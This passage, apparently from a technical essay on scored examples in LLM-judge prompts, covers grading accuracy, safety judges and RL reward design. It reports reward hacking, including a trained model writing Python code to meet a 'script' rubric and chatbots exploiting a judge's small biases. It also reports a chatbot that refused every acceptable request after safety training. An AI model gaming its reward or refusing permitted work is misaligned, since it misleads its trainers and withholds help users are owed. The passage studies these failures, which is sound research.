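Here, *t* is 0 for a reply as good as the anchor scored 2, 1 for a reply as good as the one scored 3, and 3 for a reply that deserves a 5. The typical error is 0.18 points halfway between the anchors and 0.90 points for the reply that deserves a 5. With anchors for a 1 and a 5, it would be at most 0.25 points anywhere on the scale. This is a good reason to include anchors from both ends, even if most outputs fall in the middle.

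An output is hardest to grade when it has a fault that none of the anchors have. Suppose every low-scoring anchor lacks a warning, and the next reply has all the right warnings but cites a study that doesn't exist. The anchors show what a 3 looks like when a warning is missing, but the grader has to look elsewhere to find out whether an invented study lowers the score, and by how much.

### A scored example from another category

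Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested whether one scored example helps a judge score answers to a different question. They used 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a test for judges that covers factual accuracy, relevance, maths, precise instructions and safety. Each question has four answers, one of them the correct choice. GPT-5.4 scored every answer from 1 to 10, and its judgement counted as correct only if the correct choice scored higher than the other three.

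| Example in the prompt | Accuracy with one score per answer | Accuracy with the average of eight scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Good answer, same category | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Bad answer, same category | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One good and one bad answer | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| Answer from another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

With one score per answer, an example from another category helped exactly as much as a good answer from the same category. Lail and Markham suggest that the examples make the judge's scoring more consistent in general rather than teaching it about the category. With eight scores per answer, the examples no longer helped.

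The gains are small enough to be partly chance. An improvement of 0.7 points is about 12 of the 1,730 questions. If running the same prompt again changed the result on one question in five, the difference between two runs would have a standard error of √(0.2 / 1,730), or 1.1 points. Only the bad answer's gain of 2.1 points stands out, and that was the best of four attempts.

The test also can't show whether an example moved the scores to the right level, since grading all four answers more strictly wouldn't change which one wins. But an example could help by breaking ties. Without examples, the judge had ties on 20.4% of the questions. If these were all ties for first place, it chose a wrong answer outright on only 7.9%. An example that led the judge to use more of the scale would turn some ties into correct choices. Averaging eight scores also does this, and it cut ties to 4.5%. That overlap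 would explain why the examples added nothing to the average of eight, but Lail and Markham don't report how often the judge had ties with an example in the prompt.

GPT-5.4 itself scored the examples, once each. This is like showing Ruth the ibuprofen reply with the 2 she would have given it, which can't correct her strictness. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about anchors scored by people, such as those that raised the models' average mark by 10 points in the Durham study. Lail and Markham work for Composo AI, an evaluation company, but any developer could use the methods they recommend.

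One of those methods was to add a sentence about what matters in the question's category. For maths, the sentence was an instruction to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer. When the judge gave each answer one score, this instruction raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on maths from 61.2% to 73.2%. Examples raised it to between 65.6% and 68.0%, and examples from other categories produced the highest of these figures. The margin of error on each figure is about 7 points. Across all categories, the added sentences still raised accuracy by 2.1 points when the judge averaged eight scores.

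The one-sentence criterion probably carried over better than the examples because it applies to every maths question, while each example covers only one. But with eight scores per answer, it lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on maths from 89.0% to 75.3%.

### Examples from other searches

Researchers who test search engines increasingly use LLM judges to decide which documents are relevant to each search. McKechnie and colleagues used one open-source Llama model to compare seven ways of choosing examples for such a judge. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) report in *LLMs as Assessors* that McKechnie's team concluded that the examples should come from the same search as the document being graded, and that the prompt should include many of them.

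This differs from the RewardBench 2 result, where even an example from another category helped, probably because a search query often reveals very little about what the person wants. One query in Saha and colleagues' prompts is just "Information about nobel prize". The searcher is preparing a presentation and wants as much material as possible, including the prize's history and stories about the winners, so an article about the Nobel Peace Center, a museum in Oslo, counted as relevant. This example shows a judge that the search is broad, which helps it grade the next article about the Nobel Prize but not articles for someone else's search about opera singers.

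*Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (2026) similarly criticizes ordinary prompts for presenting each example as an isolated pair of a query and a document, without explaining what makes a document relevant. The judge has to work that out, much as Omar had to guess why the ibuprofen reply lost points.

Saha and colleagues thought it impractical to provide examples for every search, so they tested giving models examples from other searches. The models had to highlight the relevant parts of Wikipedia articles, which people had already done for 120 searches. Precision is the share of the model's highlighted text that people also highlighted, and recall is the share of the people's highlighted text that the model also highlighted. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

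They tried three sets of six examples, with articles of different lengths. These are the results for GPT-4.1-mini on two collections of searches, from 2009 and 2010:

| Articles in the examples | 2009: precision / recall / F1 | 2010: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Very short | 0.62 / 0.72 / 0.66 | 0.61 / 0.75 / 0.67 |
| Medium | 0.61 / 0.67 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.70 / 0.66 |
| Long | 0.58 / 0.81 / 0.67 | 0.53 / 0.84 / 0.65 |

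With the long examples, the model highlighted more text. It found more of what people had marked, but it also highlighted more text that they had not marked, so F1 hardly changed. This resembles a change in leniency, because the examples affected the amount of highlighting more than its accuracy.

Length may not be the cause, though. If it were, the medium articles should have produced a recall between the other two, but they produced the lowest. Each length had only one set of examples, so something else about the long set could explain the difference. The comparison also didn't test a prompt without examples, so we can't tell from it how much examples from other searches helped.

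Saha and colleagues then chose examples more systematically, sorting the searches by the number of relevant articles, the length of the relevant passages, and the share of each article that was relevant. For each measure, they took six examples from one end of the range or spread them evenly across it. They report that examples from the low end produced a statistically significant improvement in both collections. A set with narrow coverage can therefore still be useful. Perhaps examples with short relevant passages show a model how to pick out a small part of a long article, which was especially difficult for the models.

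None of these experiments compares examples from the same search with examples from other searches on the highlighting task, so we can't say how much accuracy a judge loses when the examples come from elsewhere. For a chatbot judge, the loss probably depends on how much of the standard is in the question. A maths problem contains nearly everything a judge needs, while a request like "help me write a toast for my sister" omits most of that information.

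### Judges trained on thousands of examples

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so developers can use far more examples than would fit in a prompt. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three models on 70,000 pairs of answers to difficult maths problems to choose the correct answer in each pair. A choice counted only if the judge picked the same answer when the order was swapped.

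One judge, Mistral-24B, was trained to prefer correct verdicts to incorrect ones. The researchers tested it on new answers to problems it had seen in training and on answers to new problems.

| Mistral-24B | Problems from training | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7% | 38.0% |
| After training | 79.1% | 69.7% |

The untrained model did equally well on the familiar and new problems, so the new ones were no harder. Training raised accuracy by 41.4 points on new answers to familiar problems and by 31.7 points on new problems, so about three quarters of the improvement carried over. The rest depended on having seen the problem before. Both sets of problems came from the same collection, so the trained model could do worse still on a new topic.

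Singh and colleagues also trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On new problems, the trained Mistral-24B's accuracy was 68.6% for the weak models' answers and 65.4% for the strong models' answers. They interpret such drops as a failure to generalise, but the untrained model also did worse on the strong models' answers, by 2.7 points. Much of the drop may be because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot.

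A better comparison keeps the test answers the same and changes the training answers. Mistral-24B's accuracy on strong models' answers was 69.7% when it trained on strong models' answers, 4.4 points higher than when it trained on weak models' answers. Across the three models and three training methods, this gain ranged from 0.3 to 7.6 points. The judges that trained on strong models' answers lost little accuracy on weak models' answers, and some did better.

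These percentages don't apply to examples in a prompt, which leave the model's weights unchanged. They are still a reason to update the anchors when a developer replaces a chatbot with a stronger one, because the old anchors may show only the old chatbot's mistakes. Replacing a few of them with the new chatbot's mistakes is much easier than retraining a judge.

### Safety judges and unfamiliar requests

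In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) put two to four labelled examples in the prompt for each of 13 judges and had them classify other items from the same dataset. They chose the examples to include both safe and unsafe ones. As a control, they swapped the "safe" and "unsafe" labels on the examples.

| Average F1 | Requests in four languages | Requests with new slang or events | Replies to unsafe requests |
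|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Correct examples | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Examples with swapped labels | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

For the two sets of requests, examples with the wrong labels worked about as well as examples with the right ones, so the judges can't have learned much from the examples about where the line between safe and unsafe lies. For the replies, even correct examples lowered the average, and swapped labels lowered it further, mostly because a few judges did much worse. This experiment appeared in the June 2026 version of the paper but not in the current one, so it deserves less weight than the rest.

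Information about the request itself helped the judges more. The set with new slang and events has 194 requests that a judge can't classify without knowing what a recent term means. For example, "learn Chinese" is sports slang for telling a struggling player that he may soon have to play in China. When Alloula and colleagues added a short explanation of the term, average F1 rose by 0.06. Command A's score rose by 0.19, while Qwen3's fell slightly. Explanations didn't consistently help on the requests in four languages, probably because most judges already knew the regional terms.

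A prompt can therefore give a judge facts it lacks, but these facts were about the request the judge had to classify. An anchor about a different request could supply such facts only by chance.

The judges had more trouble with a new definition of harm. In one experiment, the prompt defined any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another definition made even neutral information about sensitive subjects unsafe. On the requests in four languages, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow these definitions, but they changed only about 5%. Apparently, a few sentences in the prompt couldn't replace the idea of harm they had learned in training.

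When the prompt described the same task as sorting items into two neutral categories, without mentioning safety, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. This didn't always make them more accurate. With the stricter definition, the neutral wording lowered their balanced accuracy on chatbot replies in the four languages from 68.4% to 49.4%, about the same as guessing.

These experiments changed written definitions, not anchor cases. Still, if a judge applies its own definition of harm even when the prompt plainly contradicts it, a developer can't assume that a few examples will change that definition.

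### Harm by omission when every anchor is explicit

Suppose a panel chooses anchors for a judge that labels replies "harmful" or "harmless", and all the harmful anchors contain dangerous instructions. The judge then has to label the paracetamol reply. The panel would call it harmful, because it leaves out the warning about cold remedies and someone who relies on it could overdose.

| Reply | Contains dangerous instructions | Could hurt someone | Label |
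|---|---|---|---|
| Steps for making a firebomb | Yes | Yes | Harmful |
| Steps for tampering with a car's brakes | Yes | Yes | Harmful |
| A recipe for tomato soup | No | No | Harmless |
| Advice on cleaning a kettle | No | No | Harmless |
| The paracetamol reply | No | Yes | ? |

Both middle columns match the labels on all four anchors, so a grader could conclude either that "harmful" means dangerous instructions or that it means anything that could hurt someone. The paracetamol reply is harmful only under the broader meaning.

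More anchors of the same kind won't help. Suppose a perfectly rational grader starts out 80% sure of the narrow meaning and 20% sure of the broad one, odds of 4 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, an anchor changes those odds only if one meaning predicts its label better than the other. Both meanings predict every label equally well, so the odds are still 4 to 1 after 400 anchors.

Suppose the panel adds a reply that recommends honey for a child's cough without warning that babies under one shouldn't have it, and labels the reply "harmful". If the grader expects the panel to mislabel 5% of replies, this label is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times as likely under the broad meaning. This one anchor shifts the odds to 19 to 4 in favour of the broad meaning, a probability of about 83%, which the 400 others couldn't do.

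A real judge may not learn this efficiently. If its training gave it a narrow idea of harm, it may ignore the honey anchor, as most of Alloula and colleagues' judges ignored swapped labels. The judge might also have counted omissions without any anchors, in which case the explicit anchors could make it worse by narrowing its idea of harm, much as the examples for crowdworkers narrowed the questions they wrote.

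Even a judge that understands the broad meaning can overlook an omission. It can see a dangerous instruction in the text, but it can recognise a missing warning only if it knows that the warning belongs there. The honey anchor shows that omissions count, but it contains no information about cold remedies. A pharmacist's reference answer or a short list of the warnings a good reply needs would provide that information. The explanations of new slang helped Alloula and colleagues' judges in a similar way.

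The panel also needs an example of an omission that doesn't matter. A reply about honey could mention the risk to babies but leave out how honey is made, and the panel would label it "harmless". Without an anchor like this, the judge might flag every short reply.

On a five-point scale, the honey anchor might mislead the judge about how many points to deduct for an omission. Honey can give a baby a life-threatening illness, so the panel might give that reply a 1, while the paracetamol reply might deserve a 2 or a 3. The panel would need at least one anchor with a milder omission, or a written rule about how to weigh the likely injury.

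Most of the severe errors in the medical advice described earlier were omissions, so a judge that detects only dangerous instructions could miss most of the serious harm. It could still score very well on a test set full of dangerous instructions.

### Testing a judge on a missing type

A developer can test how well a judge grades faults that its anchors don't cover by leaving some anchors out on purpose. First, people sort some scored replies by their main fault, such as dangerous instructions, missing warnings, invented facts or bad advice. The developer then leaves all the anchors for missing warnings out of the prompt and has the judge grade other replies that lack a warning. The judge then grades the same replies again with those anchors included. Repeating this for each kind of fault shows which ones the judge can recognise without an example.

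The judge should also grade the replies with no anchors in its prompt. If it catches more missing warnings without anchors than with anchors for the other faults, those anchors have narrowed what it counts as harmful. The test set also needs acceptable replies, because without them a judge that flags everything would get a perfect score.

The developer needs a fair number of replies for each fault. Suppose the judge catches 60 of 100 missing warnings without the relevant anchors and 75 with them. If we treat the two results as independent, the 15-point difference has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 100), or 6.5 points. A 15-point difference would probably be real, but a 5-point difference could easily be due to chance.

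This test works only for faults that somebody has already thought of. To catch others, a developer can adapt ETS's advice that raters should learn when to pass atypical responses to an expert. The judge can be allowed to answer that none of its anchors apply, and those replies can go to experts, whose scores can then turn them into new anchors. People should also check a random sample of the replies that the judge graded normally, because a judge that ignores omissions won't flag a reply with a missing warning.

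## Examples in graders that supply the training signal

When a judge's scores serve as a chatbot's reward, an example in the judge's prompt can change what the chatbot writes. Suppose a developer adds the ibuprofen anchor and the judge starts taking points off for missing warnings. Replies with warnings then earn a higher reward, and training makes the chatbot more likely to write them. Training can also pass on the judge's mistakes. If the anchors lead the judge to favor long replies, the chatbot will get wordier. Whether a particular mistake affects the chatbot depends on how the developer turns scores into rewards.

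### When an error of level matters

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, the chatbot writes several replies to one prompt and the judge scores them all. The training program then gives each reply an advantage:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative one less likely. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) compares GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which keeps only the replies that pass and trains the model on them.

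Suppose the five replies that Ruth and Omar graded earlier all answer the same prompt:

| Reply | Agreed score | Ruth | Omar | Advantage from agreed scores or Ruth's | Advantage from Omar's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 4 | −1.37 | +0.82 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 3 | −0.39 | −1.22 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | −0.39 | −1.22 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 4 | +0.59 | +0.82 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4 | +1.57 | +0.82 |

Ruth's strictness lowers every score and the average by one point, so it cancels out when each score is compared with the average. It also cancels out when she only picks the better of two replies. Omar's scores have a lower mean absolute error than Ruth's, but training on them would lead the chatbot to write more replies like A, the most harmful of the five.

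Suppose the developer uses rejection fine-tuning and keeps replies with a score of at least 3. With the agreed scores, the developer would keep B, C, D and E, but with Ruth's, only D and E. If a grader scored everything one point too high, the developer would keep A as well. Anchors that correct a judge who scores too high or too low overall are therefore valuable for rejection fine-tuning, but they do almost nothing for GRPO. The Durham anchors, which raised the models' marks by 10 points without improving their ranking, would have been little use for training a model with GRPO.

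A constant error cancels only if it adds the same amount to every reward, which it doesn't do with yes/no verdicts. In the earlier example of a judge whose demonstrations were mostly Yes, adding 1.0 to every margin changed the verdicts on replies 3 and 4 from No to Yes. If the verdict is the reward, their advantage under GRPO rises from −0.82 to +0.50. If a stronger bias made the judge accept all five replies, every advantage would be zero and the chatbot would learn nothing from that prompt. A lenient judge on a five-point scale causes a similar problem when it gives a 5 to replies that deserve a 4 as well as those that deserve a 5.

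Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, measured how often such ties occur. They trained two small models using judges that checked each reply against a list of criteria and gave either a true/false verdict or a score from 0 to 10 for each criterion. Scoring from 0 to 10 produced fewer ties in all eight settings and a better model in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the stronger of the two judges, it produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons, even though it made that judge's individual verdicts less accurate. Many of the differences were small, and three larger models, not people, supplied the "correct" verdicts. Still, a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of replies seems to be only a rough guide to how well it will train a model.

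### Examples in early AI feedback

AI feedback began with pairwise preferences and later moved to rubric-based rewards, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Developers put examples in the prompts even at the start.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot to be harmless without any human labels for harm, using examples at two stages. In the first, a model criticised and then rewrote its own harmful replies. It sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so the team added examples of both, all in the same format. In the second, a feedback model chose the less harmful of two replies according to one of 16 principles, and its prompt began with a few worked examples of this task. The feedback model's 182,831 choices, together with human comparisons of helpfulness, trained the preference model that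 supplied the reward.

The team also tried having the feedback model reason step by step, with examples of such reasoning. Both versions had examples, so comparing them can't show how much the examples contributed. Because the feedback model only compared replies, the examples could affect the chatbot through how the model ranked the replies, but not through the level of any score.

With too much training, the chatbot became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful prompts. Bai and colleagues don't trace these phrases to the examples. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, so the principles may have been partly responsible.

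Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, measured what examples do to the labels. Google's PaLM 2 chose the better of two replies, and the team counted how often it agreed with people. These are the results with basic instructions:

| Examples in the prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| One | 76.0% | 67.1% | 71.7% |
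| Two | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |

Each figure comes from 3,000 to 4,000 comparisons, which gives a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The small declines for summaries and helpfulness could be chance, but the gain for harmlessness is probably real. Adding eight examples to more detailed instructions lowered agreement on summaries much more, from 77.4% to 69.8%. The team also tested ten random examples for summaries, one at a time, to check whether they had picked a bad one. None did better than having no example.

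Lee and colleagues suggest that the model already understood what makes a good summary or a helpful reply, so the examples only distracted it. Harmlessness may depend more on rulings that a model can't guess, such as whether omissions count as harm.

Lee and colleagues then trained a chatbot on labels from the best prompt for each task, which for harmlessness was apparently the one with two examples. People judged 88% of its replies harmless, compared with 76% for a chatbot trained on human labels. The main results don't include a chatbot trained on labels from the prompt without examples, so we don't know whether the extra 2.7 points of agreement made any difference. In a separate test, they trained two models that differed only in how well their AI labels matched human ones. People preferred the model trained on the better labels, but Lee and colleagues caution that two models are too few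 for a firm conclusion.

OpenAI's rule-based rewards use human-scored outputs mostly to tune the judge that checks each reply. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), this judge answered simple questions, such as whether the reply apologises or uses judgmental language. The judge's prompts contained examples. To improve these prompts, researchers labelled 518 synthetic replies by hand, tried the prompts on them and edited the wording. When they later evaluated the finished chatbot, they used the same replies to choose the cutoffs that turned the judge's probabilities into yes or no answers.

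The reward itself had no cutoffs. It was a weighted sum of the judge's probabilities, added to the score from an ordinary reward model. A program fitted the weights to synthetic pairs of better and worse replies by minimising this loss:

loss = max(0, 1 + reward of the worse reply − reward of the better reply)

The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards. If the judge overestimated the chance of an apology by the same amount in every reply, the loss would stay the same, but some replies could cross the cutoff in the evaluation.

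The largest judge matched 93.6% of the human labels and the smallest matched 43.8%. These figures may be slightly inflated, because the team had tuned the prompts on the same replies. In a human evaluation, the trained chatbot avoided unsafe content 97.3% of the time and answered 97.0% of acceptable requests. A chatbot trained on human safety labels avoided unsafe content 100% of the time but answered only 84.7% of acceptable requests.

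### Revising the rubric during training

*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses examples to change the rubric while the model trains. The paper calls these examples anchors, but they are reference answers, since they have no scores and each one answers the same prompt the model is working on. GPT-4.1 wrote them with access to the rubric.

Each prompt has its own checklist, and a reply's reward is the share of the criteria it meets. At every training step, a judge compares the model's highest-scoring reply with the reference answer and looks for a criterion that the reply meets only through a loophole. For one prompt requesting a sports broadcast script, the rubric required only that the output be a script, so the model wrote Python code. The reference answer was an actual broadcast, which made the loophole easy to spot, and the judge added a criterion that rules out programming scripts.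 A reply that breaks such a criterion gets a reward of zero, however well it does on the others.

If the judge finds no loophole, it looks for the biggest difference in substance between the two answers and turns it into a new or stricter criterion. For a question about how music affects plants, the rubric had asked for detailed examples and specific studies. The reference answer named some studies and the model's reply didn't, so the judge changed the criterion to require at least two named studies or experiments. The difference can also be one in which the model's reply is better, so the reference answer doesn't set an upper limit. (A model could still meet this criterion by inventing two studies, unless the judge checks that they exist.)

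Before training, Li and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 check 10,000 of the reference answers for unmet criteria, false statements and unsafe content. Both models accepted 93.8%, and the team took its 9,000 training examples from these. Human reviewers then approved 199 of a sample of 200. Padded or dull answers could still pass all these checks.

The team also checked the judge's decisions about loopholes. Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of them when the judge had the reference answer and 67.1% when it didn't. This matters because a mistaken criterion can wipe out the reward for a good reply. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Base show what happened without the reference answers:

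| Training method | Arena-Hard | InfoBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 74.8 |
| Imitating the reference answers | 1.3 | 82.2 |
| Fixed rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 |
| Closing loopholes, without reference answers | 4.4 | 77.4 |
| Closing loopholes, with reference answers | 5.3 | 82.9 |
| Full CARE method | 10.7 | 83.9 |

Both benchmarks test how well a model handles requests. GPT-4 scored 79.3 on one and 87.3 on the other. On InfoBench, closing loopholes in the rubric without reference answers produced worse results than leaving the rubric unchanged.

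With a fixed rubric, the model's win rate against GPT-4.1's answers peaked after about 100 training steps and then fell. With CARE, it rose from 24% at step 100 to 45% at step 300 in each of three runs. Some of that rise could come from the model imitating GPT-4.1's style, since GPT-4.1 also wrote the reference answers. Li and colleagues warn that the method may over-reward stylistic conformity. But the win rate against Qwen3-8B-Thinking, which had no part in the training, also rose, from 16% to 69% over the full training run, so style is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. CARE makes each training step about 41% slower.

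### Learning the anchors' quirks

CARE's judge uses its examples to find faults in the rubric, but a judge that uses anchors to score replies directly could pass the anchors' faults on to the chatbot being trained. If every top anchor ends by telling the user to ask a pharmacist, the judge may score replies with that line slightly higher. The chatbot may then learn to add the line to every reply, even where it is irrelevant, such as in advice about tenancy law.

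*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Reward hacking occurs when training increases whatever the judge is biased towards instead of quality. Even a small bias can have a large effect because training applies it at every step. In an idealised model of training that Li and colleagues use, each step multiplies the probability of a reply by e^(*η* × reward), where *η* is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose replies with and without the pharmacist line are equally good, but the judge scores those with it 0.1 points higher, and *η* is 1. Each step then multiplies the odds of the line by e^0.1, or about 1.105. If 5% of replies have the line at first, 89% will have it after 50 steps. Few developers would notice a bonus of 0.1 when testing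 the judge on a fixed set of replies.

There is good evidence that models exploit a judge's biases. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained with a small Qwen judge wrote far too much, repeated earlier lines word for word and asked needless questions. When the researchers added a length-based reward, the models found other ways to exploit the judge. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which had not supplied rewards.

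*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that better judges reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. When a rubric left out important faults, strong judges using it preferred the trained model, while judges without a rubric preferred the model from before training. In one case from *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), specially trained judges produced better models at first. When the judge reasoned before answering, the model's quality rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 of a model whose judge had no special training. When the judges answered directly, the specially trained one produced the better model throughout.

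It is less clear whether judges pick up quirks from their anchors. Crowdworkers copied the wording of their examples, but they were writing questions, not grading. The safety judges that did about as well with swapped labels on their examples are evidence against it, since a judge that mostly ignores its anchors can't pass on much from them. No published experiment seems to have traced a surface feature from an anchor to a trained model. Researchers could extend the experiment suggested earlier for human raters by training one chatbot with a grader that has the pharmacist line in every top anchor and another with a grader that has it in only half, then counting how often each chatbot uses the line.

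The chatbot may also drift towards replies unlike any of the anchors, which judges can misgrade even without training pressure. Mu and colleagues found a similar gap in their reward model's training data, rather than in a prompt's anchors. After their first training run on human safety labels, the chatbot refused every acceptable request in their evaluation. They found that the comparisons for acceptable requests included too few low-ranked refusals, so the reward model had not learned that refusing could be wrong.

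### Refreshing the anchors

A developer can respond to drift by replacing some of the anchors with recent replies from the chatbot. Researchers have had fairly encouraging results from refreshing reward models, judges and reference answers, but they have not yet tested refreshing the scored anchors in a prompt.

The survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) reports the closest measurements, which come from robotics and driving. In one project, researchers updated a reward model between training rounds using the robot's recent attempts. The robot's success rate rose from 64% to 84% on one task and from 60% to 86% on another, 8 to 12 points higher than with an unchanged reward model. In a driving project, an AI agent edited the judge's rubric whenever progress stalled, and human experts settled disagreements. The judge's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.55 to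 0.85, and the driving model also improved.

*Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead uses harder reference answers as the model improves. The model earns 1 for beating a reference answer, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The first reference is about as good as the model's own answers, and each win replaces it with a slightly better one. The full method, which also selects the training prompts, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on three writing tests from 82.2 to 84.5. Some references are probably replaced too early, because a single win is enough and the judge's agreement with people was 0.75.

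*Writing-Zero* (2025) considered using the best reply from an earlier step as the reference, but the model's replies soon surpassed it. The method instead uses a random reply from the current group. This reference can't go out of date, but it provides no outside standard, so if every reply in the group has the pharmacist line, comparing them can't reveal that the line is a problem.

People therefore need to score new anchors, because the judge would give the pharmacist line its usual bonus. The best replies to send to the panel are the chatbot's highest-scoring ones, since successful tricks end up among them, which is also why CARE examines them. A reply that the judge scored 5 and the panel scores 2 is a very useful anchor.

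Developers can also rotate anchors from a larger pool, so that no single quirk earns a bonus at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does something similar with criteria, leaving out a random selection at each training step and scoring all the replies to a prompt on the same remaining ones. Developers who rotate anchors should likewise use the same set for all the replies to a prompt. If that set makes the judge half a point harsher, the difference cancels under GRPO, whereas differences in severity between sets would change the order of the replies if each had its own.

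With rejection fine-tuning, new anchors can change how many replies pass, so the developer has to check the cutoff after every refresh. Refreshing the anchors also makes the reward curve harder to interpret. In CARE, stricter criteria may explain why the reward dipped around steps 100 and 200 while the model was still improving. To see whether the chatbot is getting better, the developer needs people, or a judge not used in training, to compare its replies with earlier ones.
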